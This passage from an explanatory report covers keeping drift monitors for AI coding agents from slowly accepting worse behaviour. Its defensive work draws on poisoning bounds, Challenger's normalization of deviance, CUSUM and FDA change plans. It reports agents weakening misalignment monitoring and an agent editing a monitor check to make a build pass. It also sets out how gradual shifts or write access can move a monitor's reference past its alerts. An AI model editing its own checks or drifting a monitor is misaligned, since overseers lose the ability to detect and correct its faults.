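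It is hard to say how often deployed agents decline slowly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented incidents into three main groups, one of which is failures that develop over time. In some incidents, people had stopped supervising closely while the system still performed as expected. But these records cover cases that caused harm or public controversy, so they probably omit many declines that nobody noticed.

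### The cost of updating slowly

The monitor misses any steady drift up to λ times the threshold, so lowering λ leaves less room for unnoticed decline. However, the monitor then takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change. The table, which again ignores random variation, compares a decline of 0.2 standard deviations a week with a legitimate one-off change of 5 standard deviations, such as one caused by a new kind of task that needs fewer tests.

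| λ | Fastest drift that never causes an alert | First alert for the decline | Weeks of alerts after the legitimate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 a week | Never | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 a week | Week 28 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 a week | Week 17 | 51 |
| 0 (frozen) | None | Week 16 | No end |

With λ = 0.01, the monitor detects the decline almost as quickly as it would with a frozen reference, but it raises alerts for nearly a year after a change the company wanted.

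These figures assume that the monitor includes flagged weeks when it updates the reference. Many systems exclude those weeks to keep anomalies out of the reference, but in this example that makes matters worse. Every week of the decline still enters the reference because none of them triggers an alert, whereas the legitimate change is flagged immediately and therefore excluded.

Other monitors compare two windows of data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in large e-commerce operations, distinguishes a moving reference, taken from recent data, from a fixed one collected before any drift. If each window covers W weeks, a steady drift of δ per week puts the averages of two adjacent windows δW apart. The random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of √(2/W), so longer windows both widen the gap and reduce the noise.

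The agent's decline makes two consecutive one-week windows differ by 0.2, far less than the noise of 1.4. Two consecutive ten-week windows differ by 2, about 4.5 times the noise of 0.45, so the company would probably notice. But it would need 20 weeks of data, and it would see a decline of only 2 however far the agent had already moved. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detection methods, describes the same trade-off, in which small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones, and large windows may miss rapid ones.

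Whichever window the company chooses, drift detection won't show whether a change is welcome. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the goal of drift detection as finding out whether the underlying distribution has changed. An agent that runs fewer tests because its tasks have become simpler can produce the same numbers as one that has become careless.

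### How far new runs can move a reference

The examples so far use particular rates of decline. Kloft and Laskov worked out the worst case, in which every new item moves the reference as far as possible in the same direction. They were studying attacks, but their limits on how fast the reference can move come from the update rule, so they also apply to an unplanned decline.

The monitor flags any run that lies more than a radius r from the centre of the reference, and it leaves flagged runs out of its updates. An accepted run is therefore at most r from the centre, so including it in an average of n runs moves the centre by at most r/n.

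If the monitor keeps all its data, the average covers more runs each time and every new run counts for less. Write D for the centre's total displacement, measured in radii, after i new runs. Then

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the monitor instead drops one old run for each new one, n stays the same and the steps never shrink. The worst case is then

D = i/n

If a reference starts with 1,000 runs, shifting it by three radii takes at least 3,000 new runs with a fixed window. If the monitor keeps every run, it takes at least 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or 19,086. For the coding agent's reference of 30,000 runs, at 1,000 new runs a day, the same shift takes at least 90 days with a fixed window and at least about 19 months if the monitor keeps every run.

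The fixed-window result agrees with the earlier formula for the gap. One update rule Kloft and Laskov studied is an exponentially weighted mean with λ = 1/n. Under this rule, a drift of r/n per run leaves a gap of (r/n)/(1/n) = r, so each new run lies exactly on the edge of what the monitor accepts.

A monitor that reads thousands of activations would probably gain nothing from dropping the old run most similar to the new one, although this rule keeps the reference varied. In simulations with 100 points, the displacement still grew linearly under this rule. It grew faster when each point had more measurements, and with many measurements the rule did worse than the weighted mean.

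Keeping all the data helps mainly against large shifts. Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit, which lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. For a reference of 1,000 items, a shift of 0.18 radii takes at least 180 new items if the monitor uses a fixed window and 198 if it keeps all the data. Misbehaviour by an AI agent may also lie close to the boundary.

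A long memory also makes the reference slow to follow real change. After a year, the coding agent's reference would hold 395,000 runs. If the work then changed permanently, the average would need another 395,000 runs, or 13 months, to move halfway to the new level. A fixed window of 30,000 runs would move halfway in 15 days. Kloft and Laskov therefore conclude that keeping everything essentially defeats the purpose of updating, and suggest a large fixed window as a compromise.

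A reference that is never updated can also fail. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites an earlier study that used two sets of data collected at different times from the same test plant. The plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless.

### When only some of the runs are suspect

Kloft and Laskov found a much stronger limit for cases where only a share ν of the new data is suspect and the rest stays centred on the original reference. On average, the suspect runs push the centre outwards by at most ν/n radii per new run. Once the centre has moved by D, the honest runs pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. These balance when

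D = ν / (1 − ν)

| Suspect share ν | Largest average displacement, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a suspect share of 5%, the centre's average displacement stays within about a twentieth of a radius, however long the updates continue. One web exploit needed a displacement of 0.179 radii, which by the formula requires a suspect share of 15.2%. In simulation, the attempt failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, consistent with the formula.

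The calculation assumes that the starting data are clean and that the monitor accepts all the honest data. But as the centre moves, some honest items may fall outside the boundary and stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the monitor stops updating and returns to a saved safe state. In their web tests, the usual rate was 0.1% and a cap of 0.5% was practical. They suggest holding back new data (for 24 hours, for example) until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably.

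This protection depends on honest data from a source that the suspect party doesn't control. On a website, other visitors supply it. The coding agent, however, produces every run in its own reference. If its disposition changes, all its runs can move together, which makes ν equal to 1. The formula's denominator is then zero, so there is no limit and the worst case is again i/n. Kloft and Laskov didn't study AI agents, but they state their limit only for ν below 1, so it doesn't apply when one misaligned system produces all the data.

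The agent's own behaviour determines ν, so the limit on displacement can change. If the agent misbehaves in 5% of its runs, the limit is only 0.05 radii. If that share rises to 75%, the limit rises to 3 radii, and no other source of data holds the centre in place.

The cap on false alarms fails for the same reason. If the whole stream moves with the centre, few runs fall outside the boundary. The company could test the updated monitor on old runs that people have reviewed, but those runs would then serve as a frozen reference.

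Combining data from several agents restores some protection if the agents are independent, but agents running the same model may not be. If ten agents supply equal numbers of runs and only one deteriorates, ν is 10% and the average displacement can't exceed 0.11 radii.

### Detectors that were harder to move

A simple average offers little resistance to gradual change. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested whether small neural networks resist it better. They trained autoencoders on sensor readings from a scaled-down water treatment plant and retrained them only on incoming data that had not triggered an alert. They then tried to shift these detectors gradually into accepting ten recorded attacks that used false sensor readings.

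None of the attacks succeeded at full strength. Four succeeded in weakened form, although one of these was already below the alert threshold before any shift. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physics helped the detectors, because readings from a real plant have to be consistent with each other. A tank's water level, for example, depends on the flow into it. They also suggest that the networks were too small to accept an attack while still handling normal data correctly.

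In a less reassuring follow-up later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai simulated seven attacks on the same plant. With one of their two methods, they got the detector to accept six of the attacks, regardless of how long a sequence of readings it checked at a time. The seventh also succeeded at every sequence length with the original alert threshold, but only at the shortest when the threshold was halved. On artificial signals, they could make the detector accept almost any target given unlimited time. This often took more new data than the original training set contained, and they expect that natural changes or a human operator would usually interrupt such a long process. The two studies created their attack data differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

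The follow-up also tested three defences. Lowering the alert threshold made the detector harder to shift, and on the plant data the threshold could be as low as 0.05, a quarter of the original setting, without causing false alarms. Checking longer sequences of readings also helped, and reduced the F1 score for detecting attacks by only 2% to 4%.

The third defence ran two detectors, one reading 2 time steps and the other 22, and raised an alert if either found an anomaly. On artificial signals, it took 8 new samples to shift the short detector alone far enough to accept an attack of size 0.5, and 5 to shift the long one. Shifting the pair took 62, because the samples had to shift both detectors without triggering either.

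The software company could apply the same idea by running two rolling references, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01. The slower one would detect the decline in testing in week 17. But after a legitimate change, it would keep raising alerts for most of a year unless somebody reviewed the change and reset the reference.

Both studies cover only small autoencoders and attackers who control sensors, so they are weak evidence about monitors for AI agents. Measurements of an agent's work also have fewer fixed relationships with each other than measurements in a water plant. The company can check the agent's reported tests against the test log, much as a detector can compare a tank's level with its inflow. But no physical law fixes how many tests a change needs, so a gradual fall from 40 tests to 30 might not contradict any other measurement.

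## How can a reference be updated without accepting gradual deterioration?

A rolling reference can follow a decline automatically. People can produce the same result by hand if they judge each change against the last one they approved.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of its booster rockets. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when tests and flights revealed damage to the rings, both organisations raised the amount they considered acceptable.

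The share of flights with damaged or leaking seals at one joint rose from 12% to 56% as NASA increased the pressure of a leak test, which could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. The share reached 88% after another pressure increase in 1985. In a reference built from those last flights, an undamaged joint would have been the exception.

After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that one main O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the maximum of 0.090 predicted by the engineers' model, and the backup ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Mulloy told the commission that reviewers checked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", which grew each time a successful flight returned with a damaged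 ring.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman described review criteria of "gradually decreasing strictness". He found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. US aviation rules counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken one. By that definition no engine had failed, although the blades still cracked.

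In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. An organisation departs from its own standard, nothing goes wrong, and it comes to accept the departure. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find misconduct but found a clear decision process that NASA followed consistently. In a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because analysis of the damage and the success of later flights had convinced people that flying was safe.

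Feynman had used Russian roulette as a comparison, but his point was that surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. He also thought that officials had fooled themselves, so the two accounts largely agree. If people followed the process and believed its results, telling them to follow it more carefully would not have helped much. They needed a standard that their own past decisions could not change.

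### The same process in a monitor

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable model outputs trigger consequential actions, and relax their supervision because it worked last time. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often this happens. But the process requires only repeated exceptions and no visible harm, and both can easily occur when people operate a monitor.

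Adjusting the alert threshold to keep the number of alerts constant can hide gradual deterioration. Suppose the software company's reviewers can handle ten alerts a day. With the overlapping scores used earlier, 50 bad runs a day call for a threshold of about 2.95, and the monitor misses about 41 of them. If the coding agent's bad runs double to 100 a day, the company has to raise the threshold to about 3.3 to stay at ten alerts, and the monitor misses about 90.

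Bad runs can also enter the reference through dismissed alerts. A reviewer may dismiss an alert because the run was acceptable, or because it was late in the day and the queue was long. If the monitor adds every dismissed run to the reference, both kinds of dismissal count as evidence of good behaviour. If eight or nine of the ten daily alerts are correct and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those, about 600 bad runs enter the reference in a year, each apparently approved by a person.

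Temporary exceptions can do similar damage. The company might let the agent submit changes without the full test suite while a test server is down. If nobody sets an end date, the agent may still be skipping the suite a year later, and the rolling reference will consist largely of runs that skipped it. Each exception needs an expiry date, and the runs it covers should stay out of the reference.

### Small losses over many releases

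Suppose the coding agent skips a required check in 2% of its runs, and the company accepts any new version whose fault rate is no more than 10% worse than its predecessor's. After ten releases, the rule allows a fault rate of

2% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2%

This is 2.6 times the original rate, though no single release broke the rule.

Each step is also hard to detect, because reliably distinguishing 2.0% from 2.2% takes about 80,000 runs of each version. A company that tests each version on 1,000 runs would probably find no significant difference between any given release and the one before it, but the difference between the first version and its tenth successor would be clear.

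A fixed limit prevents the losses from adding up. If every version must have a fault rate of 2.5% or less, whatever its predecessor's rate was, the third release in this series would fail because its rate is 2.7%.

The company also has to decide whether to require proof that a version is acceptable or proof that it isn't. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. It would be a similar mistake to pass a version unless tests prove that its rate exceeds 2.5%, because a small test often gives too little evidence to reject a bad version. If the company instead has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.5%, a version with a true rate of 2% needs about 5,000 test runs to have an 80% chance of passing.

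### An update procedure

The reference still has to change when the work does. A procedure that allows this without letting the standard slide could have six steps:

1. Keep a frozen reference beside the rolling one, and measure new runs against both.
2. Explain each proposed change to the rolling reference.
3. Review new runs against the written standard before admitting them.
4. Test the old and new references on the same known faults.
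5. Record who approved the change, when and why, and which runs it added.
6. Keep the old reference and threshold, so that the company can restore them.

Suppose the coding agent starts doing database migrations, and its average number of tests per change falls from 40 to 36. If migrations make up 20% of the work and need only 20 tests each, the expected average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36, which explains the whole fall. If the average had fallen to 33, three tests would remain unexplained, and the company should investigate before it updates the reference. Engineers have to decide how many tests a migration needs, rather than use the agent's own average, because the agent might be testing migrations too little.

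For the third step, reviewers could read 300 random migration runs. If they would notice 60% of faults and find none, the upper bound on the share of bad runs is about 1.7%. The company can then decide whether that is low enough or reviewers should read more runs.

The fourth step works best if the company tests both references on the same faults, with both thresholds set to the same false alarm rate on reviewed runs. Suppose the old reference catches 70 of 100 seeded faults and the new one catches 61. A gap of nine could easily arise by chance if each reference were tested on a different set of 100 faults. Using the same set lets the company look only at the faults where the results differ. If the new reference misses 12 faults that the old one caught, and catches 3 that the old one missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. The company should find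 out what the 12 missed faults have in common before it approves the update.

The last two steps matter when someone finds a mistake later. If someone discovers in June that the March update admitted runs with weakened tests, the record shows which runs to remove. The company can restore the February reference and rescore everything since March, including runs that the faulty reference passed as normal.

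### Adding up small departures

A frozen reference can detect a slow decline sooner if the monitor adds up small departures instead of waiting for one large one. Engineers have long done this in factories with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which week t's figure is worse than the frozen reference. The allowance k, often 0.5, removes small random departures, and S never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset later bad ones. The monitor raises an alert when S exceeds a limit, such as 5.

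Take the earlier decline of 0.2 standard deviations a week, without random variation:

| Week | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.4 |

This CUSUM gives an alert in week 10, compared with week 16 for the simple rule, which requires a single week more than 3 standard deviations away. It also gives fewer false alerts, about one in 18 years compared with one in 14 for the simple rule, if nothing has changed and the weekly figures are independent and normally distributed. A company that tracks 50 independent measures should still expect a false alert about every four months.

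The reference a CUSUM measures from matters as much as its formula. With a decline of 0.05 a week and an update rate of 0.1, the gap from the rolling reference never exceeds 0.5. After the CUSUM subtracts its allowance, k, nothing is left to add up, so only chance variation could cause an alert. When measured from the frozen reference, the same decline causes an alert in week 24.

### A gate for automatic updates

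Some monitors automatically test each reference update before accepting it. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes such a test in a tool for coding agents. The tool compares each user prompt with short example sentences that describe either good practice or known mistakes. It raises an alert when the prompt resembles the mistakes more than the good practice, or closely matches one of the mistakes. The tool monitors user prompts rather than the agent's behaviour, but updating its reference poses the same problem.

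Users label each alert as correct or false. The tool then multiplies the weight of the example that caused the alert by 1.1 if the alert was correct and by 0.7 if it was false. It also adds the prompts from false alerts to the good examples and those from correct alerts to the bad ones. Before the new set takes effect, a gate compares its AUROC with that of the existing set. It accepts the update if AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal.

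The rejection rule prevents a sudden loss, but small losses could still accumulate over a series of updates. Ten approved updates that each lowered AUROC by 0.009 would lower it by 0.09 in total. The project's automated tests also include a fixed minimum AUROC of 0.65. This is the right kind of safeguard, but the minimum is low, since the tool scored 0.79 with the same small language model before the last round of improvements.

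The test set is also small. Its 50 good and 50 bad prompts form 2,500 pairs, so an update passes if it puts 13 more pairs in the right order, which can happen when a single prompt moves past 13 others. Wang also added reworded versions of ten misclassified prompts to the bad examples, after which AUROC on the same test rose from 0.84 to 0.92. Wang acknowledges that the higher figure therefore doesn't measure performance on new prompts. An update can pass a gate like this by fitting the test prompts, even if it is no better on new ones.

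The updates depend above all on users' labels. Each wrongly dismissed alert multiplies an example's weight by 0.7, and each correct one multiplies it by 1.1, so it takes about four correct alerts to undo one wrong dismissal. After nine dismissals, the weight reaches the tool's minimum of 0.05, and it takes 32 correct alerts to restore it. If users keep dismissing a warning because it interrupts them, the gate can reject the resulting update only if the test set covers that fault. Wang has not yet measured at scale whether users will label alerts.

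### What medical regulation adds

Medicine has an established scheme for controlling such changes. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI devices can get planned changes approved in advance. The maker describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. A change that follows the approved plan needs no new application, but a significant change outside it usually does.

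In the December 2024 text of this guidance, the FDA makes several recommendations that carry over to a monitor's reference:

| Recommendation for a medical device | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Compare each new version with both the original and the last version | Run the same faults through the frozen, current and proposed references |
| Set the acceptance criteria in advance | Choose the fault limit before seeing the results |
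| Record a failed change and don't implement it | Log every rejected update |
| Keep test data away from developers | Hide the seeded faults from whoever tunes the monitor |
| Assess the combined effect of all changes | Report total movement since the frozen date |

The FDA also restricts which version of a device can serve as the reference. Many makers gain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must use the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application. The software company could adopt the same rule, so that routine updates change the rolling reference and only a full review can replace the frozen one.

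One provision lets a maker repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed, but it can also be used to retry a bad update until it passes. A bad update with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five. The company should therefore count every attempt, and somebody other than the update's author should decide whether a repeat is justified.

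The comparison with medicine has limits. A tumour-detection device has a narrow purpose, and doctors can often establish the right answer, whereas a coding agent's work is open-ended and some of its faults have no name yet. The FDA is also independent of the maker, while the software company would approve its own updates. Finally, the guidance consists of recommendations, so it shows what a regulator considers sensible but not how well such plans prevent deterioration.

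### Who may edit the reference

None of these safeguards works if the coding agent can edit the reference, the threshold or the tests that check them. In the earlier calculation, new runs needed at least 90 days to shift a reference by three radii through the update rule, but an agent with write access could bypass the rule and make the same shift in seconds.

The agent could change the reference without a hidden motive. If a developer asks it to fix a build that fails because of a check on the monitor, changing the check's expected value is one of the quickest fixes. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened misalignment monitoring. Help Net Security reported that those agents were doing ordinary engineering work.

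The company should store the reference, the threshold and the known faults under an account that neither the agent nor any agent it starts can use. Denying the agent read access to the known faults also helps, because it could otherwise learn to avoid only those faults. The agent may propose an update, but a person should check its explanation against the runs and test logs, because the explanation could omit the change that matters.

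A tamper-evident log adds another check. Nautilus Compass links its log entries with cryptographic fingerprints, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Such a log can expose an unauthorised edit but can't prevent one, and it doesn't show whether an authorised change was wise.

The same separation should apply to people. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, had the authority to waive it and was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The shuttle programme's most senior managers apparently didn't know the constraint existed. At the software company, the manager responsible for how many changes the agent ships shouldn't be the only person who can approve a looser reference. Somebody outside the manager's team should see every approval and exception.

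### When the frozen reference goes stale

The main objection to a frozen reference is that it goes out of date. If a legitimate new kind of work shifts the agent's average by 5 standard deviations, the CUSUM raises an alert in the second week and keeps rising. People soon learn to ignore an alert that is always on, and may then miss a real decline. NASA's launch constraint had a similar weakness because it formally stayed in force, but Mulloy waived it before each flight.

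A frozen reference can go stale, which is a good reason not to use it for daily alerts about single runs. The company can use the rolling reference for those and the frozen one for a weekly or monthly measurement of total change. Then a stale frozen reference leads to one investigation instead of a queue of alerts every morning.

After a reviewed change, the company can freeze a second reference and restart the CUSUM from it. In the migration example, the new reference would start at 36 tests per change, and the company would record the new work as the reason for the fall of four. It should also keep the original reference, because a series of new starting points, each with a plausible explanation, could otherwise allow the gradual decline that the frozen reference was meant to prevent. The written standard and the fixed fault limit still apply after every restart, so the company can't use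 an explanation for fewer tests to excuse a higher fault rate.

The company can remove the cause of some false alerts without changing the standard. Wang found that about 80% of the false alerts in the tool's own records came from automatic system messages, which the tool had mistaken for user prompts. Filtering out those messages removed the alerts. Raising the threshold would also have reduced them, but it would have hidden real faults too.

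A frozen set of tests can also go stale in the opposite way, by missing faults that didn't exist when it was written. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access. The software company can likewise add new faults to its test set, but it should report results on the old and new faults separately. If the monitor used to catch 70 of 100 old faults and now catches 60 of them along with 45 of 50 new ones, the combined rate is still 70%, and only the separate figures show the decline on old faults.
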